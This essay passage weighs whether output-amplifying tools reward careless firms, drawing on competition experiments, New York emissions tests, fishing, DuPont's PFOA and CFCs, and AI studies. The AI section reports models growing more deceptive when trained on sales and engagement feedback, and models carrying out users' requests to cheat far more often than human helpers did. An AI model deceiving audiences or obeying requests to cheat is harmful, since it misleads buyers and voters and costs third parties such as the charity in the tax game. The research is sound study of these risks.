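None of these papers models a tool that makes output cheaper but leaves the cost of care unchanged, so this paragraph is an inference from the formula. The term *c*′(*a*) is the cost of extra care, not the cost of production. If a machine makes a product ten times cheaper but treating the waste from each unit costs the same as before, *c*′(*a*) does not change, and neither does the level of care the firm chooses. The careful firm's handicap grows, as the previous section showed, and it may lose much of its market, but it has no new reason to stop treating its waste. Premise 2 can therefore be true, and premise 3 can follow from it, without firms copying their careless rivals.

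Competition can wear down care when a tool shrinks profit margins below the cost of that care. Suppose production costs €10 a unit, competition keeps prices 10 per cent above that, and waste treatment costs 20 cents a unit. A careful firm, which treats its waste, sells at €11 and earns 80 cents a unit. If the tool cuts production costs to €1 and the market price falls to €1.10, but treatment still costs 20 cents, the careful firm loses 10 cents on every unit. It must charge more than its rivals, treat less of its waste or close. If firms still earned €1 a unit before treatment, the careful firm could keep paying to treat its waste.

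The tool can also raise the cost of care indirectly. If skilled workers are hard to find, an hour they spend checking costs the firm what they would otherwise have produced. A tool that lets them produce ten times as much in an hour makes checking more expensive, unless the price of what they make also falls tenfold. When checking becomes more expensive, *c*′(*a*) rises and the firm chooses less care. A firm whose owner mainly wants to avoid being personally responsible for harm also chooses less care, because the tool increases output and with it the profit from cutting corners.

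### What experiments have found

Laboratory studies of competition and morality have given conflicting results. In an experiment by Bartling and colleagues, which Dewatripont and Tirole discuss, sellers chose both a price and whether to make a clean product or a cheaper, polluting one. More competition did not reduce the concern participants showed for the people harmed by the pollution. This fits the irrelevance result, since the sellers could adjust their prices, whereas participants in the mouse experiment could only choose whether to take the money.

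Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, examined how much such results depend on how the experiment is designed. They invited independent teams to design online tests of whether competition affects moral behaviour, and ran 45 of the designs with 18,123 participants. Each design compared a competing group with a non-competing one. In one, people received 10 pence for each puzzle they reported solving. Those in the competing group could win another 70 pence by reporting more than a randomly chosen opponent, which gave them a stronger reason to lie. In another design, people competed for a £10 prize and then decided how much of a separate 50 pence to give to charity.

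Across all the designs, competition made behaviour slightly worse. The pooled effect was a Cohen's *d* of about −0.085. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, and researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small. If behaviour follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the competing group would behave worse than one from the other group about 52 times in 100, compared with 50 if competition had no effect.

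Results differed between designs much more than chance could explain. After allowing for chance, Huber and colleagues estimated that the effects had a standard deviation of 0.17 to 0.19 across designs, about twice the size of the average effect. If those effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in roughly three designs out of ten. A single experiment of this kind therefore gives little information about competition in general. Huber and colleagues also examined design features, such as whether cheating helped people to win, but these explained very little of the variation.

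The participants were individuals who competed against strangers for a few minutes and small sums. The study is good evidence that a competitive setting does not by itself make most people much less moral. It cannot show what happens when a large company must choose between its standards and its profits, because nobody in the experiments had shareholders, employees or a business to lose.

### Emissions tests in New York

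A field study of garages comes closer to the pressure that premise 4 describes. In New York State, private garages test whether cars meet emissions standards. The state fixes the price of a test, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere during the study, so garages can compete by being lenient but not on price. A driver whose car fails is 11 per cent less likely to return to the same garage the following year, and a regular customer's repairs are worth far more than the test fee.

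In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues analysed 28 million tests done at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. The pass rate was 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points higher for each additional garage within 0.2 miles. The larger figures come from comparisons that adjust for the car's make, model, age and mileage, and for the neighbourhood. About 7 per cent of cars failed, so each additional rival meant that roughly one in a hundred cars that should have failed passed instead. Bennett and colleagues estimated that there would have been at least 39,000 more failed tests if no garage had had a rival nearby.

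Several comparisons suggest that leniency explains the pattern. Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of police departments and utilities, did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours. The effect was also much stronger for cars built before 2001. Mechanics can erase a car's fault codes shortly before a test, and the rules made this easier with older cars. New garages responded most strongly to competition. They were stricter than established garages where they had no rivals nearby, but their pass rates rose quickly with the number of competitors. Owners of luxury cars, who were less likely to switch garages, did not receive more lenient tests where competition was greater.

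Bennett and colleagues caution that they cannot definitively show cause and effect, because garages choose where to open and competition is therefore not randomly assigned. If their interpretation is right, the study is strong evidence for premise 4 in a market with fixed prices and customers who dislike care. Dewatripont and Tirole expect competition to reduce care under those conditions, so the findings support their exception and don't contradict their main result. The findings also come mostly from small local businesses. A large firm may have a valuable reputation to protect and can often set its own prices, though its misconduct can affect many more people.

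### Evidence from large firms

Carmakers are large and set their own prices. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* (2017) describes research by Kejia Hu and Sunil Chopra, who used roadside measurements of 288,350 vehicles in Europe between 2000 and 2012. Their models indicated that fierce competition made carmakers more likely to break the limits on nitrogen oxides. Tightening the limits without better monitoring had almost twice the effect of their two measures of competition combined.

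This is some evidence against the irrelevance result, which suggests that competition should have no effect where firms set their own prices. One possible explanation is that developing a cleaner engine takes a lot of research, and the cost of that research does not rise in proportion to the number of cars sold. The result's assumption of constant returns would then be false. Hu and Chopra also found that carmakers did more to keep two kinds of car within the limits: expensive cars, whose profit margins could cover the cost, and low-powered cars, whose buyers were less likely to mind losing some performance. However, the findings rest on statistical models, and a roadside sensor can detect excess pollution but not the reason for it.

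How a large firm rewards its managers may affect care as much as the number of its rivals does. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, a manager who receives a tenth of the profit behaves like a full owner who cares ten times as much about harm, because the manager earns less from cutting corners. Raising the manager's share of profit therefore reduces care even if competition stays the same. They cite a study of American nursing homes by Gupta and colleagues, which found that private equity ownership, which usually brings strong profit incentives, increased the short-term mortality of Medicare patients by 10 per cent.

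Having fewer competitors does not guarantee more care either. Thanassoulis (2023), in *Competition and Misconduct*, presents a model in which markets with many small firms can resist misconduct, for example if firms respond to new rivals by specialising, or if the misconduct provokes an emotional reaction in those who would have to commit it. Large rivals also sometimes cooperate to avoid taking care. Ale-Chilet, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Colluding against Environmental Regulation*, studied three German carmakers that agreed to limit the size of the tanks holding a fluid that removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust. Smaller tanks left more room for luggage but increased pollution. A carmaker that fitted larger tanks on its own would have had to sell cars with less luggage space than its rivals', and the agreement let all three avoid that choice. It benefited both the carmakers and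 their customers, but once the pollution is counted it reduced total welfare by an estimated €1.57 billion to €5.57 billion.

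## What happened when earlier technologies amplified harmful activity?

Most of the evidence so far covers a few minutes in a laboratory or a few years in one market. The histories of fishing, Teflon manufacture and ozone-destroying gases span several decades, long enough to see how a powerful technology affected total harm and what, if anything, reduced that harm. All three cases are well known because of how they turned out, so they can show how the mechanisms work but not how often each outcome occurs.

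### Fishing boats that grow more powerful every year

An echo sounder helps a fishing crew find shoals it would otherwise miss, satellite navigation lets it return to the same spot, and a bigger engine gets it there sooner. Palomares and Pauly (2019) examined more than 50 studies of such improvements. They concluded that a vessel's capacity to catch fish grows by about 2 per cent a year on average, according to SeafoodSource's *Study technological creep doubles commercial fishing capacity every 35 years pressuring stocks*. At that rate, a fleet doubles its fishing power every 35 years without adding a boat.

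The world's fishing fleet also grew, from an estimated 1.7 million vessels in 1950 to 3.7 million in 2015 (Rousseau, Watson and colleagues, 2019, *Evolution of global marine fishing fleets and the response of fished resources*). Its total engine power rose from 25 to 145 gigawatts (Saving Seafood, 2019), so the average vessel had about 2.7 times as much power in 2015 as in 1950. In most countries, the catch from a given amount of fishing effort fell to a fifth of its 1950 level.

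Pauly said in *New technology allows fleets to double fishing capacity* (2019) that the world's marine catch had been falling by 1.2 million tonnes a year since 1996. Pauly thought the new equipment was only helping the industry make up for scarcer fish, by letting boats fish deeper and farther out to sea. The figures do not separate the effect of better equipment from that of more boats, but both increase total fishing power.

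Premise 2 applies unusually strongly to fishing. For a fishing crew, care mostly means leaving fish in the sea, and better equipment increases the catch the crew gives up by doing so. A crew that can catch one tonne a day gives up one tonne by staying in harbour for a day, or two tonnes if new equipment doubles its catch. Other boats may also catch much of what the crew leaves behind, so the replacement argument is stronger here than for a factory deciding whether to treat its waste.

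There is much less evidence for premise 3, that indifferent actors gain ground, because none of these studies sorted crews by how much they cared about the stock. The scale effect is enough to cause the decline even without a shift toward indifferent crews. Other crews, including future ones, bear most of the resulting loss.

Whether a government can prevent this depends partly on what it limits. Many fisheries managers regulate the days and hours a vessel may fish and the techniques it may use, but they usually ignore growth in fishing power, according to the University of British Columbia, where Palomares and Pauly did their research. Suppose a government lets ten boats fish for 100 days each. If better equipment increases their fishing power by 2 per cent a year, then after 35 years the same 1,000 days at sea will put twice as much pressure on the fish. To offset that increase, the government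 would have to cut the allowance to 50 days per boat.

A limit on the catch itself avoids this problem. If the fleet may land 5,000 tonnes a year, better equipment such as sonar lets it reach the limit in fewer days and with less fuel, and the fish are no worse off. But the government has to set the limit low enough and enforce it, and many governments fail at one or both. More powerful boats also make cheating more rewarding, since a crew can land twice as much illegal fish in a night.

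Fisheries scientists generally find that closely managed stocks are in better condition than unmanaged ones, although countries that can enforce limits differ from the others in many ways. In Mongabay's *Twice as many fishing vessels now but it's harder to catch fish* (2019), Rousseau said that developed countries had started to reduce their fleets, and took this as a sign that those countries know sustainable management is possible. The reductions are evidence that governments have acted, but not that fish have recovered. Rousseau also warned that the oceans might not be able to sustain more efficient vessels unless countries reduced the number of vessels.

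### DuPont and the chemical C8

In fishing, millions of crews each do a little of the damage, whereas a few executives at the chemical company DuPont made the main decision about perfluorooctanoic acid (PFOA), which the company called C8. PFOA stabilises the reaction that produces Teflon, which had been dangerous and difficult to make in bulk without it. DuPont released PFOA into the air, ground and water around its West Virginia plant from 1951 to 2013, and the total had passed 1.7 million pounds by 2003.

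In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2026; working paper 2017) used thousands of internal documents from lawsuits against DuPont to work out whether its PFOA pollution was profitable. The study centres on a meeting in May 1984. By then, people at the company knew that PFOA was toxic, did not break down in the environment and built up in human blood. Employees had also quietly collected tap water near the plant and found PFOA in it.

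The executives considered three options. They could stop using PFOA, keep using it but install an incinerator to limit the pollution, or carry on as before. The medical and legal departments favoured stopping. The executives chose to carry on, and DuPont went on to more than double its production. Shapira and Zingales estimated what was at stake, converting later sums to their value in 1984:

| Item | Value in 1984 | What the estimate covers |
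|---|---|---|
| Profit from using PFOA | About $1.1 billion | $100–200 million a year, continuing until 2013 |
| Cost of incineration | $18.8 million | $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run |
| Harm to health | $369 million | Six diseases among 70,000 people living nearby |
| Legal penalties | About $100 million | Fines and settlements from 1997 to 2017 |

If the incinerator had prevented all the harm in the table, each dollar spent on it would have avoided almost $20 of damage. The true ratio may have been higher, because the health estimate leaves out environmental damage and the lower quality of life of people who fell ill. Incineration would also have let DuPont keep the profits from Teflon, so it was clearly the best of the three options for society.

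The calculation was different for shareholders, mainly because the penalties came so late. In 2005 DuPont settled a class action over drinking water for a reported $107 million, and agreed to pay for a health study and medical monitoring worth around $350 million. That year it also paid $16.5 million to settle with the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) over its failure to disclose information. The largest payment was $670 million in 2017, to settle about 3,500 personal lawsuits. A company could have covered the 2017 payment by setting aside about $31 million in 1984 at that year's interest rate of 9.8 per cent.

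An incinerator costing $18.8 million would therefore have saved DuPont $100 million in penalties, but only if the company was caught. On these figures, the incinerator was worth buying only if the chance of being caught was above 19 per cent. Penalties after 2017 would change this result only slightly. For example, another $1 billion penalty in 2025 would have been worth about $22 million in 1984, which would lower the break-even chance to about 15 per cent.

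Shapira and Zingales think the executives would have put the chance below 19 per cent. They point out that DuPont lost in court only after several unlikely events:

- The farmers who first sued found, through a family connection, a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies and knew how to search their records.
- DuPont's staff, including one of its own lawyers, wrote candid emails without realising that opponents could later obtain them.
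- West Virginia's highest court had just begun to let people claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill.
- The lawyers spent $70 million of the class action settlement on a health study of about 65,000 people, which connected PFOA to six diseases.

If these four events were independent and each had a 50 per cent chance, the chance of all four happening was about 6 per cent. But this is the chance of only one route to punishment, and there may have been others. If there were four such independent routes, the chance that at least one would lead to punishment would be about 23 per cent, above the break-even figure.

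Better evidence comes from an amnesty that the EPA offered in 1991 to companies that had failed to report chemical risks. It brought in 11,000 reports, four times as many as the EPA had received in the previous fifteen years. Undetected failures to report were clearly common, so an executive in 1984 could reasonably have expected to escape notice. We still cannot know what probability of being caught the executives had in mind, or whether they thought in those terms at all.

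The case only partly fits the argument about amplification. PFOA made it possible to produce Teflon on a large scale, and the pollution grew with output. But premises 2 and 4 explain little here. Care would have cost less than 2 per cent of the expected profit, and DuPont was far from the point at which competition makes care unaffordable. The main factor was that DuPont gave almost no weight to harm outside its own property. A firm like that will refuse even a very cheap safeguard unless someone makes it pay for the damage.

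DuPont was much more careful with its own workers than with the public. In 1981 it learned that PFOA had caused eye and nostril defects in unborn rats. It then monitored the babies of seven women who worked with the chemical, found similar defects in two, and moved its female workers out of the unit. It did not warn the public. The documents do not suggest malice, and the record of the 1984 meeting reports a consensus that low exposure was not a health hazard, although that record omits important findings.

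One later episode does resemble premise 3. In the early 2000s 3M, which had supplied PFOA to DuPont for half a century, announced that it would phase out the chemical, and DuPont began to make its own. The pollution therefore continued after the more cautious firm withdrew. 3M was cautious only by comparison, since it had also kept damaging findings from the public. DuPont stopped using PFOA in 2013, shortly after an independent panel had reported the six diseases. It switched to GenX, a chemical from the same family, whose long-term health effects are still uncertain.

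### Why producers accepted a limit on ozone-destroying gases

DuPont was also the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap and non-flammable gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where they release chlorine that destroys ozone. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office for the ozone treaties, ozone loss lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground, which increases the risk of skin cancer, cataracts and crop damage. This harm falls on the whole world, so each producer bears very little of it.

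Yet in 1986, two years after the meeting about PFOA, DuPont announced that it would support a global limit on CFCs. Governments adopted one, the Montreal Protocol, in September 1987. It originally required industrial countries to freeze their production and consumption of the main CFCs at 1986 levels and then halve both by the end of the 1990s. It also gave developing countries more time and restricted trade with countries that did not join. Later amendments turned the cuts into a complete phase-out and covered many more chemicals.

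A popular explanation is that the large producers expected to profit from substitutes. Suppose a CFC costs $1 a kilogram to make, a substitute costs $3, and competition keeps prices 10 per cent above cost. A firm that switches alone must charge $3.30 while its rivals charge $1.10, so it loses nearly all its customers. But if a treaty stops everyone from making CFCs, producers earn 30 cents on each kilogram of the substitute, compared with 10 cents on each kilogram of CFC. The industry's total profit then rises as long as sales fall by less than two thirds, and the firms with the best research laboratories probably gain the most.

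This explains why a producer might lobby for a limit while refusing to switch voluntarily. It is less convincing as an account of what DuPont knew in 1986. The company had cut back its research on substitutes a few years earlier and had none ready to sell on the scale of CFCs. Many customers could also switch to products DuPont did not make, such as pump sprays.

Firms had other reasons to support a treaty. Scientists had reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, which made some regulation much more likely. The United States had already banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, and further American rules would have restricted American producers but not their foreign rivals. A firm that expected regulation had good reason to prefer a common rule, even if it expected no extra profit from substitutes. Profit from substitutes seems likely to have made the treaty easier to accept, but it was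 probably not the only motive.

### How well the ozone treaty has worked

Under the treaty, countries have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, the Ozone Secretariat reported in November 2026. The ozone layer is recovering slowly because the chemicals already in the air take decades to disappear. The official scientific assessment of 2022 expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continued, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The full report of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

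The size of the hole in a single year is a poor guide to this trend. WMO (2026) reported that the 2025 hole was one of the smallest in decades, but unusual weather made the 2026 hole the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. According to NOAA (2026), the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting substances had still been at their 2000 peak. NOAA still expected the ozone layer to recover later this century.

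The remaining problems come largely from activities that the original limits did not cover. The treaty exempted ozone-depleting substances that factories use to make other chemicals, because negotiators expected this use to decline and only about 0.5 per cent of the substances to escape. A study described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) found that this use grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, and that about 3.6 per cent escapes. On these figures, emissions are about 19 times what they would be if use had stayed at its 2000 level and only 0.5 per cent escaped. The study estimated that these emissions could delay the ozone layer's recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years.

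Some of the substitutes, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, as the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) notes. Governments agreed in 2016 to reduce HFCs as well, through the treaty's Kigali Amendment. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026).

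### Why the outcomes differed

| | Fishing | PFOA | Ozone-destroying gases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could outsiders observe the harm? | Partly, through falling catches | Hardly at all until the 2000s | Yes, by measuring ozone and the gases themselves |
| Who had to change? | Crews of millions of vessels | One company and its supplier | A small number of large producers |
| Was there a cleaner alternative? | Mainly catching fewer fish | A cheap incinerator | Substitutes, at a higher price |
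| What reduced the harm? | Enforced limits, in some places | Lawsuits, after decades | A common rule |

DuPont is the most useful comparison, because the same company made opposite choices about PFOA and CFCs within about two years. Differences in character are therefore unlikely to explain much. The availability of a cleaner alternative can't explain the contrast by itself either, since DuPont did not build the incinerator even though it was cheap.

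How easily people could observe the harm seems to matter more. Scientists anywhere could measure ozone, but almost nobody outside DuPont and 3M knew that PFOA was in the water. American regulators relied on companies to report the risks of older chemicals. DuPont used several names for PFOA in its reports, which made the evidence harder to piece together. When tests exceeded the company's own safety guideline of 1 part per billion, it raised the guideline to 150.

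By contrast, the governments that belong to the Montreal Protocol can compare what countries report with measurements of the air. In November 2026 they were discussing a gap between the two for HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas. The Ozone Secretariat reports that they asked for more scientific analysis and encouraged countries to share their measurements voluntarily. The measurements had revealed the gap but had not yet shown who was responsible for it.

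Enforcement also depended heavily on the number of actors. Governments could change what went into refrigerators and spray cans worldwide by limiting a small number of CFC producers. To enforce a catch limit in fishing, however, a government must check what thousands of boats bring ashore, and those boats may share the stock with fleets from other countries.

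## Do AI tools make careless behaviour pay better?

Overfishing, PFOA and CFCs did their damage over decades. AI tools that write text and code have been widely used for only about four years, but researchers can run experiments with them, and their users leave detailed records. To support the argument, the evidence has to show a share effect or a scale effect, not just that these tools sometimes cause harm.

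### Training a model to sell

A company that uses AI to write its advertisements can train the AI on whatever sells best. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether such training makes a model less honest, even when it is instructed to stay truthful. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles.

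For each product, the model wrote two pitches. Another model, GPT-4o mini, then played 20 customers with different biographies, who each commented on the pitches and picked one. El and Zou's simpler method retrained the model on the pitch most customers preferred. Their other method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict the customers' comments. They tested the models on 1,024 new items for each task. Simulated customers, voters or readers compared the trained model's text with the untrained model's, and GPT-4o checked each text for false claims and other harmful content.

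El and Zou report that a 6.3 per cent increase in sales came with 14.0 per cent more deceptive marketing. In elections, a 4.9 per cent gain in votes came with 22.3 per cent more disinformation and 12.5 per cent more populist rhetoric. On social media, 7.5 per cent more engagement came with 188.6 per cent more disinformation and 16.3 per cent more encouragement of harmful behaviour.

A gain of 6.3 per cent means that the trained model won 56.3 of every 100 comparisons instead of 50. The sales and election figures combine results from different models or training methods, while the table compares each model with its own untrained version, using text feedback throughout.

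| Task and model | Wins per 100 comparisons | Texts with false claims, before training | Texts with false claims, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing is Llama's increase from 2.3 to 2.6 per cent, or about three more pitches in a thousand. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times and flagged the same share before and after training in two of the checks, so the whole increase comes from the third. The social media result for Qwen is much firmer, because the rate of inaccurate posts nearly trebled and all three checks found an increase. But Llama's posts became more accurate after the same training.

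The results also depend on the simulated audience. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with basic facts such as age, income and education, misleading sales claims and populist rhetoric still rose by nearly a fifth on average, but the average rise in election disinformation disappeared. They also showed pairs of Llama's sales pitches to real people, who preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2 per cent). This suggests that simulated buyers were a good guide to which pitches people like, but it doesn't show that real buyers reward false claims, which they might discover when the product arrives.

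Deception also seems to explain only a small part of the gains. Suppose a careful company used the trained Qwen model for its social media posts, but replaced every post flagged as false with one from the untrained model. Even if all the flagged posts would have won their comparisons, the company's win rate would fall only from 57.5 to about 55.1 per cent. The same precaution would reduce Llama's win rate in sales from 55.9 to about 54.6 per cent. A careful company could therefore keep most of the benefit if checking was cheap and caught the false claims.

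The experiment therefore gives little evidence of a share effect. It didn't measure a scale effect either, since the number of texts stayed the same. It does show that harm per text can rise when a company trains an AI model to increase sales and doesn't check the results, even if nobody there wants to deceive anyone.

### Asking a machine to cheat

A person can also use AI to cheat deliberately. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied this with a game in which lying paid. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one US cent for every point they reported, so they could earn more by reporting higher numbers than they had seen. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had a machine do it. Köbis and colleagues ran one study with 597 people and another with 801, and found similar rates of honesty in both:

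| How participants reported the rolls | Share who chose honesty |
|---|---|
| Reported the numbers themselves | 95% |
| Gave the machine a rule for each number | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

In experiments by Köbis and colleagues, people cheated more when they could leave the details to the machine. For example, they could turn a dial towards profit without having to write "if the die shows 1, report 6". Köbis and colleagues think this makes people feel less bad about being dishonest.

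The percentages probably exaggerate the differences, however. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so somebody who picked a setting at random would have counted as honest about 14 per cent of the time, which is close to the observed rate. With the example data, one of the three options was honest. But the main findings held when Köbis and colleagues measured the size of the reported numbers instead, so the number of options can't be the whole explanation.

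In a third study, 390 people playing a game wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human helper and for an AI model. By the writers' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people did not ask for more cheating from machines than from humans. Across this game and a similar one about tax, human helpers carried out about 25 to 40 per cent of the requests for full cheating, although they earned more by obeying, while the AI models carried out about 60 to 95 per cent.

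The ten rolls added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents and full cheating earned 60. If a human helper obeys requests for full cheating at most 40 per cent of the time and otherwise reports honestly, asking for it adds at most 10 cents on average. With a machine that obeys 95 per cent of the time, asking adds about 24 cents. Someone who asks for honesty earns about 35 cents with either helper, because both nearly always obeyed honest requests.

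This is good evidence for a mechanism that could produce a share effect, though not the one in premise 2. The machine removes an obstacle that only dishonest people faced, the risk that their helpers would refuse. It doesn't make care more burdensome. The experiment measured the earnings from cheating, but not whether cheats took business from honest rivals.

The tax game comes closer to the kind of harm this argument is about, because a third party lost money. Participants earned income by sorting numbers and then declared it, and 35 per cent of what they declared went to the Red Cross. The models complied about 60 per cent of the time, which was less often than with the die rolls but still more often than people did. Participants intended to declare slightly less of their income through a machine (82.9 per cent) than through a person (85.0 per cent).

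Warnings reduced the machines' compliance, but their wording and position mattered. In the die-roll game, three of the four models still most often obeyed requests for full cheating after a general reminder about fairness. In the tax game, the same reminder made most models largely honest if it came at the end of the user's instructions. The most effective warning in both games also came there, and explicitly banned the particular kind of cheating. A user who wants to cheat won't add such a warning, so the company that runs the service would have to add it and anticipate each kind of cheating. The models in the study, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are well behind those now in use, which may comply at quite different rates.

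Köbis and colleagues also predict a scale effect, because they expect people to delegate more tasks as machines become cheaper and easier to use. Their studies do not establish this. When participants had a choice, only about half delegated, and after the later studies 74 per cent said they would rather do the task themselves next time.

Delegation may also do little harm where the temptation to cheat is weaker. In the experiments in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants who could secretly hand their decisions to a language model did so about 41 per cent of the time. Payoffs were nearly the same as when everyone knew they were dealing with a person.

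### Does making outpace checking?

Most people who use AI at work aren't trying to cheat, but they may produce more work than anyone can check. He et al. followed 802 developers for 28 months at a software firm where reviewers couldn't keep up with the code changes. The average active developer proposed about 21 changes a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026, ten months after an order to double output.

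The extra changes seem to have been substantive. The typical change grew from 35 to 61 lines, and new features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance. These findings and the flat rate of reversals are evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that faster work with less human review quickly fills a product with faults.

Even when the fault rate is steady or falling, a scale effect can increase the total number of faults. He et al. estimate that reversals per developer rose 1.4-fold while all changes rose 1.8-fold, so each change was less likely to be reversed. Bug fixes rose 2.6-fold, but He et al. could not tell whether these dealt with old faults or with new ones in AI-written code. If the faults were new, the scale effect was larger than the reversals suggest.

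The extra work fell mainly on the reviewers, each of whom handled about twice as many changes. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. The firm had chosen to measure merged changes, so a change that a colleague studied closely counted the same as one that nobody read. Careless developers could have gained from this, but the study didn't sort developers by how careful they were, so it cannot show whether they did.

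A much larger study suggests that the later stages of software production limit the gains from faster coding. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. Developers using all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code, saved 180 per cent more sets of changes and worked on 50 per cent more projects. But they published only 30 per cent more releases, the finished versions that people can install.

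Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by saying that AI output and human effort are poor substitutes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that extra code could not make up for human effort at all. A simplified version with one stage and equal weights shows what this implies:

output = (½*x*⁻³ + ½*y*⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here *x* is the amount of code and *y* is the human effort of reviewing and releasing it, and both start at 1. If *y* stays at 1, output cannot rise above about 1.26, however large *x* becomes. Seventeen times as much code then produces only about a quarter more finished software.

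This bottleneck limits the scale effect, because most of the extra code does not become a new release. But it also increases the reward for skipping the human stages, as in the earlier example of the worker who spends two hours checking each item. A developer who publishes code without reading it can release far more than one who reads it first. The study does not show how many developers publish code they haven't read.

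Publishing more software doesn't seem to have brought developers more users overall. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, including those of Apple and Google. The number of new apps rose in most of them from mid-2025, but the total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any. A larger share of new apps failed to attract even a modest number of users. Either many of the extra apps were poor or people hadn't discovered them yet. A developer who rushes out apps may therefore gain little, although users could have shifted from careful developers to careless ones without changing the total. The researchers measured quality only indirectly and did not cover software that companies write for their own use.

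The *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025), from Google's research programme on software teams, concluded that AI magnifies the strengths of high-performing organisations and the dysfunctions of struggling ones. It describes AI in almost the same terms as Toyama's law of amplification. The report drew on survey responses from nearly 5,000 technology professionals and more than 100 hours of qualitative data.

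If that is right, AI should widen the gap between well-run and badly run teams. But a well-run team can still ignore the harm it causes to outsiders, as DuPont did while being very good at making Teflon. The finding is evidence of neither a share effect nor a scale effect, though it offers some hope where good management and care for outsiders go together. Google also has a commercial interest in the finding, because a company that sells AI tools benefits if customers blame disappointing results on their own organisations. Google Cloud (2025) announced the report on a page that also promoted Google's own AI product, and told readers that the greatest returns come from good internal platforms, clear workflows and aligned teams.

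### When strangers have to do the checking

The firm in He and colleagues' study paid its own reviewers, but the work of checking can also fall on people who had no part in the decision to use AI, which makes it an externality. This happened to the small team that maintains curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet. An estimated thirty billion copies of curl are in phones, cars, televisions and servers. For years the project paid rewards to people who reported security flaws.

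During 2025 the curl team received a flood of worthless vulnerability reports, many of them produced with AI. AI had made it easy to write a plausible report, but the team still had to check whether the flaw existed. The sender might win a reward and lost little by being wrong. This was a clear share effect, since careless reports crowded out careful ones and the proportion that described real vulnerabilities fell. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026. It also moved its reporting system to GitHub, but returned to HackerOne on 1 March, as curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, announced in *curl security moves again* (2026).

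Then the junk reports almost disappeared. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that 15 to 16 per cent of reports identified real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before the junk surged. Many of the others described ordinary bugs. Nearly all the reports still showed signs of AI, so the senders hadn't stopped using it.

The end of the rewards may have discouraged some careless senders. But Stenberg told etn.se, in *New problem*, that the main reason was better tools, and that many other projects had seen the same change. Maintainers of more than 25 of them, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, had confirmed the trend in an informal poll. It is unlikely that all of these projects had just stopped paying rewards. If Stenberg is right, the share effect lasted only until the tools became good at checking as well as writing.

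The number of reports kept rising. By late May the team was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the rate in 2024, according to Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*. Somebody has to verify each report and judge how serious it is. If the flaw is real, they must also write a fix, work out when it first appeared and publish an explanation. Stenberg was spending almost every working day on this and worried about the health of the other maintainers.

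These reports also do outsiders a lot of good, unlike exhaust from a leaf blower. Every valid one leads to a fix, which protects curl's users from anyone else who might find the same flaw. By November 2026, the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year. But the benefit is spread over billions of devices, while most of the work falls on a few people.

Even a well-funded sender can create a lot of this work. On 5 November, at the project's request, Anthropic's free scanning service sent curl a list of 45 supposed vulnerabilities. Stenberg reported in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and following the advice in the last one would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Most of the findings did need fixing, but people still had to decide which ones mattered.

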